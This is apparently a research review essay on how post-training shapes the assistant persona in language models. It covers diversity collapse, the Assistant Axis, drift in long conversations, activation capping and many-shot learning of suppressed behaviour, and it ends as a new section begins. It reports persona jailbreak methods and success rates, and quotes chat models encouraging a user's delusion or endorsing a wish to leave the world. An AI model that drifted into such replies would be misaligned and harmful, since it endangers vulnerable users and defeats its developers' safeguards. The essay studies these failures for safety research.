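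To find out how post-training narrows the output, Yang and colleagues let the base Llama 3 70B write most of each answer. Whenever its top choice had a low probability, a small chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, supplied a single word. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor then fell quickly. They conclude that the base model can already produce these predictable continuations, and that post-training steers it toward them with stylistic openings such as "Sure". The sharpened-prior view would predict this if a few words in the assistant's manner are strong evidence that an assistant is writing. However, Yang and colleagues measured only how predictable the text became and didn't check whose voice it was in.

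Models differ in which post-training stage narrows their output most. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and direct preference optimisation cut it by 20.5%, but in the 13B model the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate pipeline with public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either preference optimisation or RLHF then lowered it to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed the output in all three cases, but it left Nguyen's coin-flip scores for OLMo 3.1 32B flat.

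*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about the cause of diversity loss. It tests 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. The Think and Instruct lines go through the same sequence of training methods with different data, and they lose different amounts of diversity. So there is probably no general answer to whether RLHF or supervised fine-tuning narrows a model more. The study also finds that the loss is in the weights, not in the format of the written reasoning that some of the models produce before answering.

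### Random numbers, games and poems

Models with a narrower range of outputs do worse at tasks that call for unpredictability. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own chat version gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were far closer to uniform, although 7 was their most common answer too.

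People also tend to say 7. The chat model may favor it because post-training shifts the model from producing something like a table of random draws to answering like a person asked to think of a number. The experiment can't confirm this, and the results would look the same if post-training had only exaggerated the base model's own slight bias.

The models also played two games against a program that could read their probabilities and pick the best reply. In hide and seek, the model picked a hiding place and the program searched one location. The scores below are wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70B models.

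| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In rock paper scissors, the post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do. The base models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

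West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest in which three 70B models each wrote five poems on each of four topics. Human judges ranked a base-model poem as the most original on all four topics, but never ranked one as the most pleasant. This is a difference in register, and only weak evidence of a change of identity.

In one exception, all three Tülu 70B models spread their choices more evenly than the base model did when they wrote ten random numbers in a row. They did so by avoiding repeats, which a truly random process wouldn't do. Once a model has 7 in its context, it no longer strongly prefers 7 and favors a different number. A single earlier number can therefore override a default that looked very firm when tested alone.

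### Personas on request

A direct instruction can override the default identity as well. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) assigned 15 historical personas to Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model. When a system prompt told it to, the model adopted the assigned identity 100% of the time, as judged by Claude Opus 4.6. Its answers matched the persona's worldview less closely, scoring 59 out of 100. When given 32 relevant facts in context instead of the instruction, the model adopted the identity only about half the time.

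These numbers measure role-play on request, so they don't establish whether a model would drift from the assistant persona without being asked. They do show that a model with a very consistent default persona can still write as someone else. The gap between identity and worldview shows that a model given a new name may adopt only part of the new character.

*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports similar evidence from a simulation in which agents with assigned personas wrote 145,090 posts and comments. A classifier correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a text 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance, so the models did not write every persona in the same voice. But a classifier can also identify personas by topic. If one persona is a beekeeper, mentions of hives would identify her posts even if she wrote exactly like the default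 assistant.

Direct comparisons of how well base and chat models express personas are scarcer. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) includes a small one that uses pruning (removing some of a network's connections) to bring out a chosen persona. With the better of its pruning methods, the base version of Llama 2 13B scored 66.0% on a test of wealth-seeking and the chat version scored 70.5%. Another method gave 64.5% and 65.0%. At least in this pair of models, post-training hadn't made wealth-seeking harder to bring out.

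However, post-training can damage a model's ability to take another point of view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish default collapse, in which a model favours one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from a loss of steerability, in which it stops following instructions to take a different one. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism.

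At the start, the models could take either side when told to. Supervised fine-tuning made the favoured side the default on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, the models became steadily worse at following instructions to take the other side, and when they failed, they gave the trained answer whichever side they were told to take. The same decline occurred under RLHF and preference optimisation, and it was larger when Dierking and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original model.

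When steering failed, the models usually also failed to identify which answer expressed the requested view, so most of the failures weren't refusals. Further training only on questions that tested this restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly intact. The ability to express the opposing view lasted longer in free-form answers, where some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

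This suggests that an identity can become nearly fixed in a way that reweighting alone doesn't explain, since reweighting makes other characters rare but leaves them intact. A model that can no longer predict what another character would say can't write convincingly as that character, and may also fail to treat the character's words as evidence about who is speaking. The experiment differs greatly from normal post-training, though. It applied a deliberately one-sided signal to one value at a time, and Dierking and colleagues say they don't intend it to describe deployed models. It shows that a model can develop a sharp default and lose flexibility at the same time, while the role-playing results show that a model can have a sharp default without losing flexibility.

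### Text outside the assistant's turns

If post-training changed only how the model writes the assistant, a chat model should behave like a base model everywhere else. Claude Opus 4.6 fit this prediction well when it continued a poem request as notebook metadata. Marks and colleagues report that chat models' completions outside dialogues generally look very similar to base models'. On this evidence, the assistant's share of the prior depends on the context. It is close to 1 after the chat template has opened an assistant's turn, and perhaps very low in a plain text file.

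The coin-flip test points in the other direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its base model, strongly favoured the outcome that leads to its preferred task, even though the coin lands in the user's turn, where the assistant isn't speaking. The preference persisted across 50 versions of the test, which Marks and colleagues built from five tasks the model prefers and five it would rather avoid. They swapped heads and tails so that a bias towards the word "heads" couldn't explain the result.

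The assistant's voice depends on the format, but its preferences can show up outside its turns. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two tests remove different amounts of the format. The poem request has no dialogue labels. The coin-flip text opens with a label for the human's turn, describes tasks for an assistant and stops just before the assistant would start work, so a model could predict the flip partly from what it has learned about conversations involving this assistant.

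In another example, which has no dialogue labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a document of instructions for making anthrax and always changed the subject immediately. This behavior is harder to explain as a prediction about a conversation. But developers train especially hard against such content, so it could reflect a narrow block on dangerous text rather than the assistant's wider preferences. A coin flip in a news story with no assistant in it would be a cleaner test.

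Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the coin-flip result. Post-training may have made the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, which they call persona leakage. The model may have learned to predict situations that turn out the way the assistant would like. Or the network itself may have acquired preferences like the assistant's. They think the model's ordinary completions outside dialogues are evidence against strong versions of this last explanation, because the model shows no sign of pursuing its own goals in them.

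If the assistant's preferences belong only to the assistant character, a model that starts writing as Dana could lose them along with its identity as the assistant. If they have spread to everything the model writes, Dana might miss the lake house and still refuse to help the man in the conversation hurt someone.

### Why a sharp default says little about a long context

Comparisons of short outputs can at best measure the odds of each persona at the start of a conversation, and extreme odds are hard to measure. If a persona other than the assistant has a 0.1% chance of answering, a sample of 50 answers has only about a 5% chance of including it, so the sample would almost always look the same as one from a model where the chance is one in a million. Yet the second model would withstand about twice as many turns of contrary evidence. Short outputs also don't show how much evidence a turn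 carries, or how much weight the model gives it.

Yang and colleagues tested how unexpected context affects the branching factor. When they replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and chat models, then fell as the model generated more text. In another test, they gave models a task, a partial plan, and news of how the plan was going. The branching factor was higher when the news was of an event that ruined part of the plan than when everything was going as expected, but the difference was smaller in heavily post-trained models.

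A chat model's output is therefore narrower in some contexts than in others. But the branching factor alone doesn't show whether the assistant persona has weakened or survived. The assistant may have many reasonable ways to respond to a ruined plan, which would raise the branching factor without any change in persona. Both base and chat models also usually become more predictable as they continue their own text, whatever voice it is in, so a model that had thoroughly settled into writing as Dana by turn forty could be as predictable as the assistant was at turn two.

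## Measurements inside the network

A chat model's activations may show whether it is still writing as the assistant even when the variety of its output doesn't, because the network must somehow represent which character it is writing as. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of three chat models that separates the default assistant from other characters. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. The direction is a good measure of how closely an answer resembles the assistant's usual answers, but the measurement can change even when the character hasn't.

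### Traits as directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, represents the token in its context. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many properties of text, such as its sentiment, correspond to directions in this space. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v of length 1 is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far h lies in that direction. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

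Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to character traits in *Persona Vectors*. To find a direction for sycophancy, for example, they ask a model the same questions under system prompts that encourage flattery and under prompts that discourage it. The persona vector is the average activation for the first set of answers minus the average for the second. Researchers can use the vector to detect the trait in new answers, or to steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations as it writes. Some harmful fine-tuning also shifts models along directions like these.

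### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues wanted to find a direction for the assistant as a whole, whereas a persona vector captures one trait. They drew up 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, including gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. They chose questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

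Another model judged whether each answer played the role fully, played it only partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. For each role with enough successful answers, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over every token of those answers to get a role vector, usually at the middle layer. For the default assistant, they averaged 1,200 answers to the same questions, given under neutral system prompts or none. The Assistant Axis is then

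v = a − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

where a is the default assistant's average activation and r₁ to r_K are the vectors of the K fully played roles.

This definition guarantees that the default assistant lies further along the axis than the average role does, so we learn nothing from finding it there. We learn more from a separate analysis, in which Lu and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the role vectors alone. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first component ran from characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant, and the roles fell in almost the same order along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92).

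They then placed the default assistant on this component, scaled so that the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. It landed 0.03 from one end. On the other leading components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. So the assistant is extreme in the main way the roles differ and fairly average in the others.

The choice of roles could have influenced this result, because a list with many ghosts and leviathans tends to make the contrast between fantastical and professional characters look important. Separate vectors for partly played roles, in which the model still called itself an AI, may also have shifted the first component towards the assistant. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the default assistant wasn't near either end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference of averages. In their three main models, that difference has a cosine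 similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer.

The models also differ in ways that the shared first component hides:

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components needed for 70% of the variation between roles | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Some of the traits closest to the default assistant | calm, methodical | pensive, educational | patient, diplomatic |
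| Usual character when steered away from the assistant | nonhuman | human | human or nonhuman, about equally |
| Conversations with the most drift | therapy and philosophy, with some in writing | therapy and philosophy | philosophy |

### What was there before post-training

Lu and colleagues also gave the chat version's role-playing answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis on its activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat version's, and the vectors for individual roles had similarities above 0.99. They take this as a sign that the differences between characters were probably already in the base model.

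However, both models were reading the same text. The comparison shows that a base model can distinguish a bard from a consultant, but it doesn't show how often the base model would write as either. If a model without post-training gives nearly the same role vectors, those vectors may mostly reflect the text and only slightly reflect what the chat model has learned about being an assistant.

Lu and colleagues also took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the completions had more speakers who were therapists, consultants or similar professionals, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the phrase was "I would describe myself as", the speakers more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became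 less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's mentioned creativity and curiosity less often.

These base models had no chat template or instruction to be an assistant, so the axis must come partly from helpful human characters in pre-training. This supports Marks and colleagues' claim that post-training selects and refines an existing character.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides similar evidence for individual traits, from two families of open models. Vectors for four personas were present at the earliest pre-training checkpoint available, and vectors taken from a base model could still steer its post-trained versions. The one clear exception was the chat version of Apertus, one of the two families, in which early vectors for evil had almost no effect. Post-training therefore generally keeps these directions, but it can change how strongly the model responds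 to them.

Some features do seem to be specific to chat models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched for them in Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder. This is a small network that describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature has a direction d_base in the base model and another, d_chat, in the chat model. Their relative length is

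Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

Δ is 0.5 when a feature is equally strong in both models and 1 when its direction in the base model has zero length. Earlier researchers treated features with Δ close to 1 as new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues found 3,176 such features when they used the same training method as those researchers.

Many of the features that seemed specific to the chat model turned out to be false positives. The original training method penalises long directions, so it can remove a feature's base-model direction even when the feature is weakly present in that model. It can also represent the same concept in the base model through a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues detected both errors by checking how well each supposedly new feature could account for the base model's activations. They then switched to a method that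 limits the number of active features without penalising length, which almost eliminated the errors. The remaining chat-specific features responded to false information, personal questions, the chat template and various grounds for refusal, among other things.

The share of under 1% that Marks and colleagues cite for such features therefore depends partly on how researchers train the crosscoder. Even one such feature could affect the persona. If the man in the earlier example asks whether his assistant misses the lake house, a single feature for personal questions might lead the model to answer that it is an AI.

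### Steering a chat model away from the assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. They assigned these roles in system prompts and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually took on the job but still described themselves as AIs. Steering away from the assistant made them more likely to identify as the character. When Qwen played an economist and was asked where it came from, it named Alibaba without steering and São Paulo when steered. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma both adopted a mystical, theatrical voice.

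Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona and then ask a question that invites a harmful answer. These succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without the persona, the same kinds of question got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced the jailbreaks' success rate, often because the model still discussed the topic but gave harmless advice. Steering away from the assistant raised the success rate only slightly.

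The axis therefore influences both identity and values. But steering changes the activations directly, which no user could do, so it doesn't measure how easily a conversation would move the model. The jailbreak rates are more relevant to that question. A single system prompt made harmful answers many times more common, although the prompt assigned the model a role.

### Drift over fifteen turns

To study conversations in which the user doesn't ask the model to play a role, Lu and colleagues had other language models act as the user. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain, they wrote five user profiles, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and generated 20 topics per profile, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns each. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet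 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user.

The models mostly stayed within the assistant's usual range on the axis during coding and writing conversations. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved towards the role-playing end and finished much lower. This happened with every pairing of the three models and three simulated users. The coding conversations were short, however, and *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in coding sessions that run to thousands of steps.

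The simulated users weren't neutral, either, because they were instructed to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior" in the other model. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but a user with this goal may push much harder than most real users. In one message, the user accused the model of "still performing" a routine about how its training constrained it. The experiment shows that such conversations can move the models, but it doesn't measure how often real conversations do.

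Lu and colleagues then examined which user messages preceded low positions on the axis. They converted 15,000 messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and used these to predict the position of the model's next answer. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end of the axis. Low positions followed emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice, and demands that the model describe its own experience.

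This pattern isn't what we'd expect if each message gave the model a lasting push. Write p_t for the model's position at turn t and m_t for the user's message. If pushes accumulated, we would have

p_t = p_(t−1) + g(m_t) + noise

and the latest message would predict the change well. Suppose instead that position depends only on the latest message:

p_t = f(m_t) + noise

The change is then f(m_t) − f(m_(t−1)) plus noise. Neighbouring messages in one conversation are usually similar, so the two f terms nearly cancel and leave mostly noise. The message would predict the position well but the change badly, as Lu and colleagues found.

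The result is therefore some evidence against gradual accumulation, at least over 15 turns and as measured on this axis. It isn't decisive, because each message partly reflects what came before it. A simulated user at turn twelve is replying to what the model wrote at turn eleven. Adding the previous position to the regression, alongside the latest message, would show more directly whether the history has its own effect.

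In one case study by Lu and colleagues, a jailbreak made Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the axis fell. The position gradually returned to the assistant's range when the user moved on to ordinary requests for explanations. The user then asked how to get a fake passport. Qwen refused in half of the reruns, whereas it had answered the earlier unethical questions every time, so the ordinary requests had clearly brought back part of the assistant. But it didn't refuse in the other half, even though its position looked normal, which suggests that the earlier conversation was still affecting its answers in a way the axis didn't measure.

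### Position and harmful answers

If low positions mean that the assistant persona has weakened, they should predict worse behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. The first turn assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question, and the second asked one of 440 harmful questions. Lower positions for the first answer were followed by a higher rate of harmful second answers, with a correlation of r = 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

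Squaring these correlations gives 0.15 to 0.27, so position accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in harm. Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed answers close to the assistant's end, so a position there is fairly good evidence of safe behaviour on the next turn, although the fake-passport example shows that a harmful answer can still follow. A position far from the assistant shows only that the model could be playing one of many other characters, most of them harmless.

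The experiment also relied on assigned roles. A model that reaches the same position because a user is grieving may not be more willing to help with ransomware.

### Activation capping

Steering changes every answer, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues designed activation capping to act only when the model moves too far from the assistant. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

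h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to exactly 10. Despite its name, the method sets a floor. Everything at right angles to the axis stays as it was.

Capping worked best with a threshold close to the default assistant's average position, applied to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80. The rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues selected these settings using the same kinds of test, which may make the result look somewhat better than it is. They didn't report capping results for Gemma. Because the 60% reduction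 is relative, a jailbreak that had worked 65% of the time would still work about 26% of the time.

They also replayed the user messages from conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping on. In one conversation, a user became convinced that he and Qwen were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and mentioned that his family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told him, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, it hedged and stopped encouraging the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised that the user was in serious distress.

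These replays are good evidence that activity along the axis contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that another character had replaced the assistant. In the replies that Lu and colleagues quote from these two conversations, the model misjudges the user but doesn't take another name or claim to be human. Those replies could come from a different version of the assistant, as the persona selection model allows, or from the usual assistant being much too agreeable.

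### Replication in other languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, and two of their runs had a similarity of 0.969 with each other. The direction is therefore stable and doesn't depend on using all 275 original roles, although the 30 were drawn from them.

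They then built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and it was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. The axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so noise explains only part of the gap. The link with web text was also strong in Gemma 2 27B (a rank correlation of 0.83) but weaker in Llama 3.3 70B (0.48).

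Steering worked across languages too. Yoo and colleagues used a jailbreak, translated into nine languages, that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Qwen gave clearly harmful help 51% of the time without steering, 23% with strong steering towards the assistant and 58% with steering away from it. Steering away along a language's own axis produced about two percentage points more harmful help than steering away along the English axis.

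Capping settings transferred badly from English to other languages. On the English axis, Qwen's default answers in all 30 other languages fell below the English threshold, so capping would alter them even when nothing was wrong. Answers in languages with little text on the web were lowest. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a smaller shift would put the model fully in a role in these languages, which would fit with the languages' higher jailbreak rates.

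In the same study, Qwen fully played its assigned roles in 82% of its answers in the languages with the most web text, but in only 38% in the languages with the least. We'd expect the opposite if the assistant persona were weakest in the languages with the least web text. Qwen may be worse at acting in languages such as Swahili, or the judge may be worse at recognising acting in them. Either way, a lower position in one language than in another isn't a reliable sign of a weaker assistant persona.

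### How loose the tether is

A similar problem affects comparisons between topics. Suppose the man with the cover letter describes his divorce, and the model replies warmly that it is an AI but is glad to listen. That reply sounds less like a consultant than the model's earlier edits did, so the reply's position should fall, even though it is what the assistant should say. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when Gemma drifted during writing tasks. They think this was probably because users had asked for particular creative voices, and a model that supplies one is following instructions.

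The very close match between base and chat role vectors is another reason to think that topic and style account for much of the movement. When Lu and colleagues measured the conversations with the first principal component instead of the axis, therapy and philosophy conversations sometimes began at a lower position, before the model could have drifted, which also suggests an effect of topic and style. To separate topic from character, researchers could collect many replies to the same message, have people judge which ones are still the assistant's, and test whether position predicts those judgements.

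A model may keep much of its assistant persona even when it fully plays another role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of output from Gemma 3 4B: ordinary answers, answers as one of four assigned characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and stories about other characters. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder for a single model, and kept the features that distinguished the three settings. At the middle layer they studied, ordinary answers shared 44 of these features with the assigned characters but only 7 with the stories.

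Amplifying some early-layer features could also bring the assistant back. When Danilov and colleagues did this while the model was playing a character, the model broke off and commented on how it would play the part. This suggests that an assigned character is more like a performance by the assistant than an independent persona. A position far from the assistant's end could then mean that the assistant is acting, with its features still partly active. Danilov and colleagues tested a small model with four roles and 50-token answers, so the result may not hold for the larger models that Lu and colleagues tested.

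Danilov and colleagues also identified a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode, which separates role-play and stories from the assistant's usual detached manner. It sometimes switched on during ordinary chats when the user expressed strong emotion, and the assistant then behaved in a bizarre, theatrical way. Gemma entered this state at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues consider it a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. If so, drift may be sudden in some models and gradual in others, and averaging 100 conversations would make both look like a smooth decline.

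ICML's 2026 abstract for *The Assistant Axis* omits the mapping of character archetypes, the mystical style and the base-model result, but it keeps the claim that post-training only loosely tethers models to the assistant persona. The claim is well supported in one sense, since ordinary-looking conversations made all three models drift and some of those conversations ended in dangerous advice. But "loosely" also implies a comparison, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure drift in models with more or less post-training. There is also no scale for converting a position on the axis into the probability that another persona is answering. The tested models are well behind the current frontier, and none used reasoning, since Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode.

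## Experiments that add examples to the context

Adding examples to the context measures the prior over personas more directly than reading activations does. Researchers choose a behaviour that post-training made rare, add more and more examples of it to the context, and record how likely the model is to continue the pattern. In the chat models studied this way, the behaviour usually returned, sometimes after only a few examples. This is good evidence that the assistant persona is sensitive to context. It is weaker evidence that a new character has replaced the assistant, because models also learn ordinary tasks from examples.

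### How the experiments work

In-context learning is when a model picks up a pattern from its context while its weights stay the same. Researchers who study it with personas mostly use yes-or-no questions from a collection by Perez and colleagues (2022). For each question, the model reads a statement and answers whether it would say it. One statement in the psychopathy set, for example, is that social norms and ethics are arbitrary. The researchers build a chat in which the assistant has already answered many such questions as a psychopath would, then measure the probability that it answers the next one the same way.

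In these experiments, researchers write the assistant's earlier answers as well as the user's questions. This lets them test whether a model ignores strong evidence against the assistant persona, which they couldn't do with user messages alone.

Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that enough examples in the context can bring back behaviour that post-training suppressed, including harmful behaviour. The two main studies that have since modelled this effect used chat models from 2024, so they can't show whether the effect is weaker in newer models.

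### A law with a prior and an efficiency

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from the same use of Bayes' rule as the log-odds formula for conversations. They treat the model as unsure which of several sources the examples come from. Suppose there are two sources, the suppressed behaviour and the usual one. After n examples of the suppressed behaviour, the probability that the model continues it is

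p(n) = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)]

where

- ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the suppressed and usual behaviours, which add up to 1;
- P₊ is the probability of the example's answer if the suppressed behaviour is the source;
- P₋ is the probability of the same answer if the usual behaviour is the source;
- K is the efficiency, which sets how much the model learns from each example.

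The law is easier to read as a weighted average:

p(n) = q · P₊ + (1 − q) · P₋

Here q is the probability that the suppressed behaviour is the source, and its log-odds are

log [q / (1 − q)] = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + n · K · log(P₊/P₋)

Each example therefore provides K · log(P₊/P₋) nats of evidence, and the curve levels off at P₊. K is much like the discount λ, which described how far a model ignores evidence, but K also reflects how informative the examples are, so it can be greater than 1.

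For the psychopathy questions and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues fitted K = 0.064 and P₊ = 1.00. As an illustration, if the prior is 0.01 and P₋ is 0.05, each example adds about 0.19 nats of evidence, and the odds are even after 24 examples (second column of the table). The other two columns show the results if training had made the prior a hundred times smaller, or had halved K instead.

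| Examples | Prior 0.01, K = 0.064 | Prior 0.0001, K = 0.064 | Prior 0.01, K = 0.032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| 24 | 52% | 6% | 14% |
| 48 | 99% | 51% | 52% |
| 72 | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

Both changes delay the halfway point to about 48 examples. A smaller prior moves the curve to the right without changing its steepness, while a smaller K stretches it out, so we can tell them apart only by measuring the whole curve. The starting probability is particularly uninformative. A hundredfold difference in the prior changes it by just one percentage point, because even the usual behaviour gives the psychopath's answer 5% of the time.

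### What training changed in toy models

To find out which of these quantities post-training changes, Arora and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on strings of symbols from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose output depends on a hidden state. Each process supplied about a fifth of the data, so the correct priors were roughly equal, and the fitted priors were too. The fitted K was generally higher when each example was longer and so more informative. These results suggest that the law's terms measure what they are meant to measure, at least in this setting.

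They then fine-tuned the models on strings from only one of the five processes. After a certain amount of training, which was greater for larger models, the prior shifted abruptly to that process. After light fine-tuning, the models could still continue strings from the other four processes if the context held enough examples. After heavier fine-tuning, P₊ for those four processes fell as well, so no number of examples would have fully restored them.

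Direct preference optimisation had a stronger effect. Each training pair contrasted a string from the favoured process with one from another process. A very small amount of this training suppressed the other processes so much that examples could no longer restore them. More training also made the models worse at continuing the favoured process. The curves eventually collapsed, and neither the Bayesian law nor its competitors fitted them well.

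So training can do more than lower a prior, as Dierking and colleagues also found with cultural values. The toy result may not apply to chat models, though. Real preference training usually compares two sensible answers to the same question, whereas the rejected string in the toy experiment came from an entirely different process. The models that learned from examples also had only about 22 to 114 million parameters, and nothing in their data resembled a character.

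### Llama 3.1 with and without post-training

For a more realistic test, Arora and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on three of the persona question sets and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The chat model had lower priors for the unwanted behaviours, but with enough examples its q still approached 1. They concluded that post-training lowers the prior of harmful behaviour but doesn't make the behaviour harder to learn from examples.

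Their own fitted values make the second half of that conclusion doubtful. They fitted two distributions for each persona set. The table shows P₊ for the first, and the values for the second are similar.

| | K, base | K, chat | P₊, base | P₊, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
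| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

K is lower in the chat model on all three persona sets, by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. This suggests slower learning, but the evidence in each example also depends on P₊/P₋, and P₋ is hard to estimate because the curve may not show it directly.

For psychopathy, if P₋ is 0.05 in both models, each example carries 0.39 nats in the base model and 0.19 in the chat model, so post-training has halved the speed of learning. But a base model that never gets much above 61% on a yes-or-no question may never get as low as 5% either. If the base model's P₋ is 0.40, each example carries only 0.06 nats in that model, and post-training has made learning about three times faster. Wolf and colleagues' measurements favour the second possibility. They estimated that each sentence carried about five times as much evidence in a chat model as in its base model.

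After many examples, the base model gives the persona's answer only about 60% of the time, while the chat model gives it nearly always. Post-training seems to have made the model much better at following a pattern consistently, even a pattern that post-training discouraged. Part of the gap may instead arise because the base model's performance got worse when the context held very many examples.

On HarmBench, the changes go in the opposite direction. K is higher in the chat model, but the level at which the curve flattens falls from 0.85 to 0.39. If that is right, post-training limits how far examples can restore harmful answers, which a lower prior alone wouldn't do. But the law fits these data much less well. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the typical error was about 19% of the average probability on HarmBench, compared with roughly 2% on the persona questions. For Gemma 2B, the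 typical HarmBench error was larger than the average probability itself.

A good fit also doesn't show that a model is doing Bayesian inference. Across seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, most of the differences in accuracy between the Bayesian law and rival formulas weren't statistically significant. In the toy models, however, the Bayesian law was the best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Arora and colleagues say their results strengthen the case that language models are Bayesian but don't prove it.

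These fits support the view that post-training lowers the starting probability of an unwanted persona, but they don't settle whether it also slows learning. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have changed so little because it uses far less computation than pre-training. If so, a model with much heavier post-training could behave more like the toy models that examples couldn't restore.

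### S-shaped curves and steering

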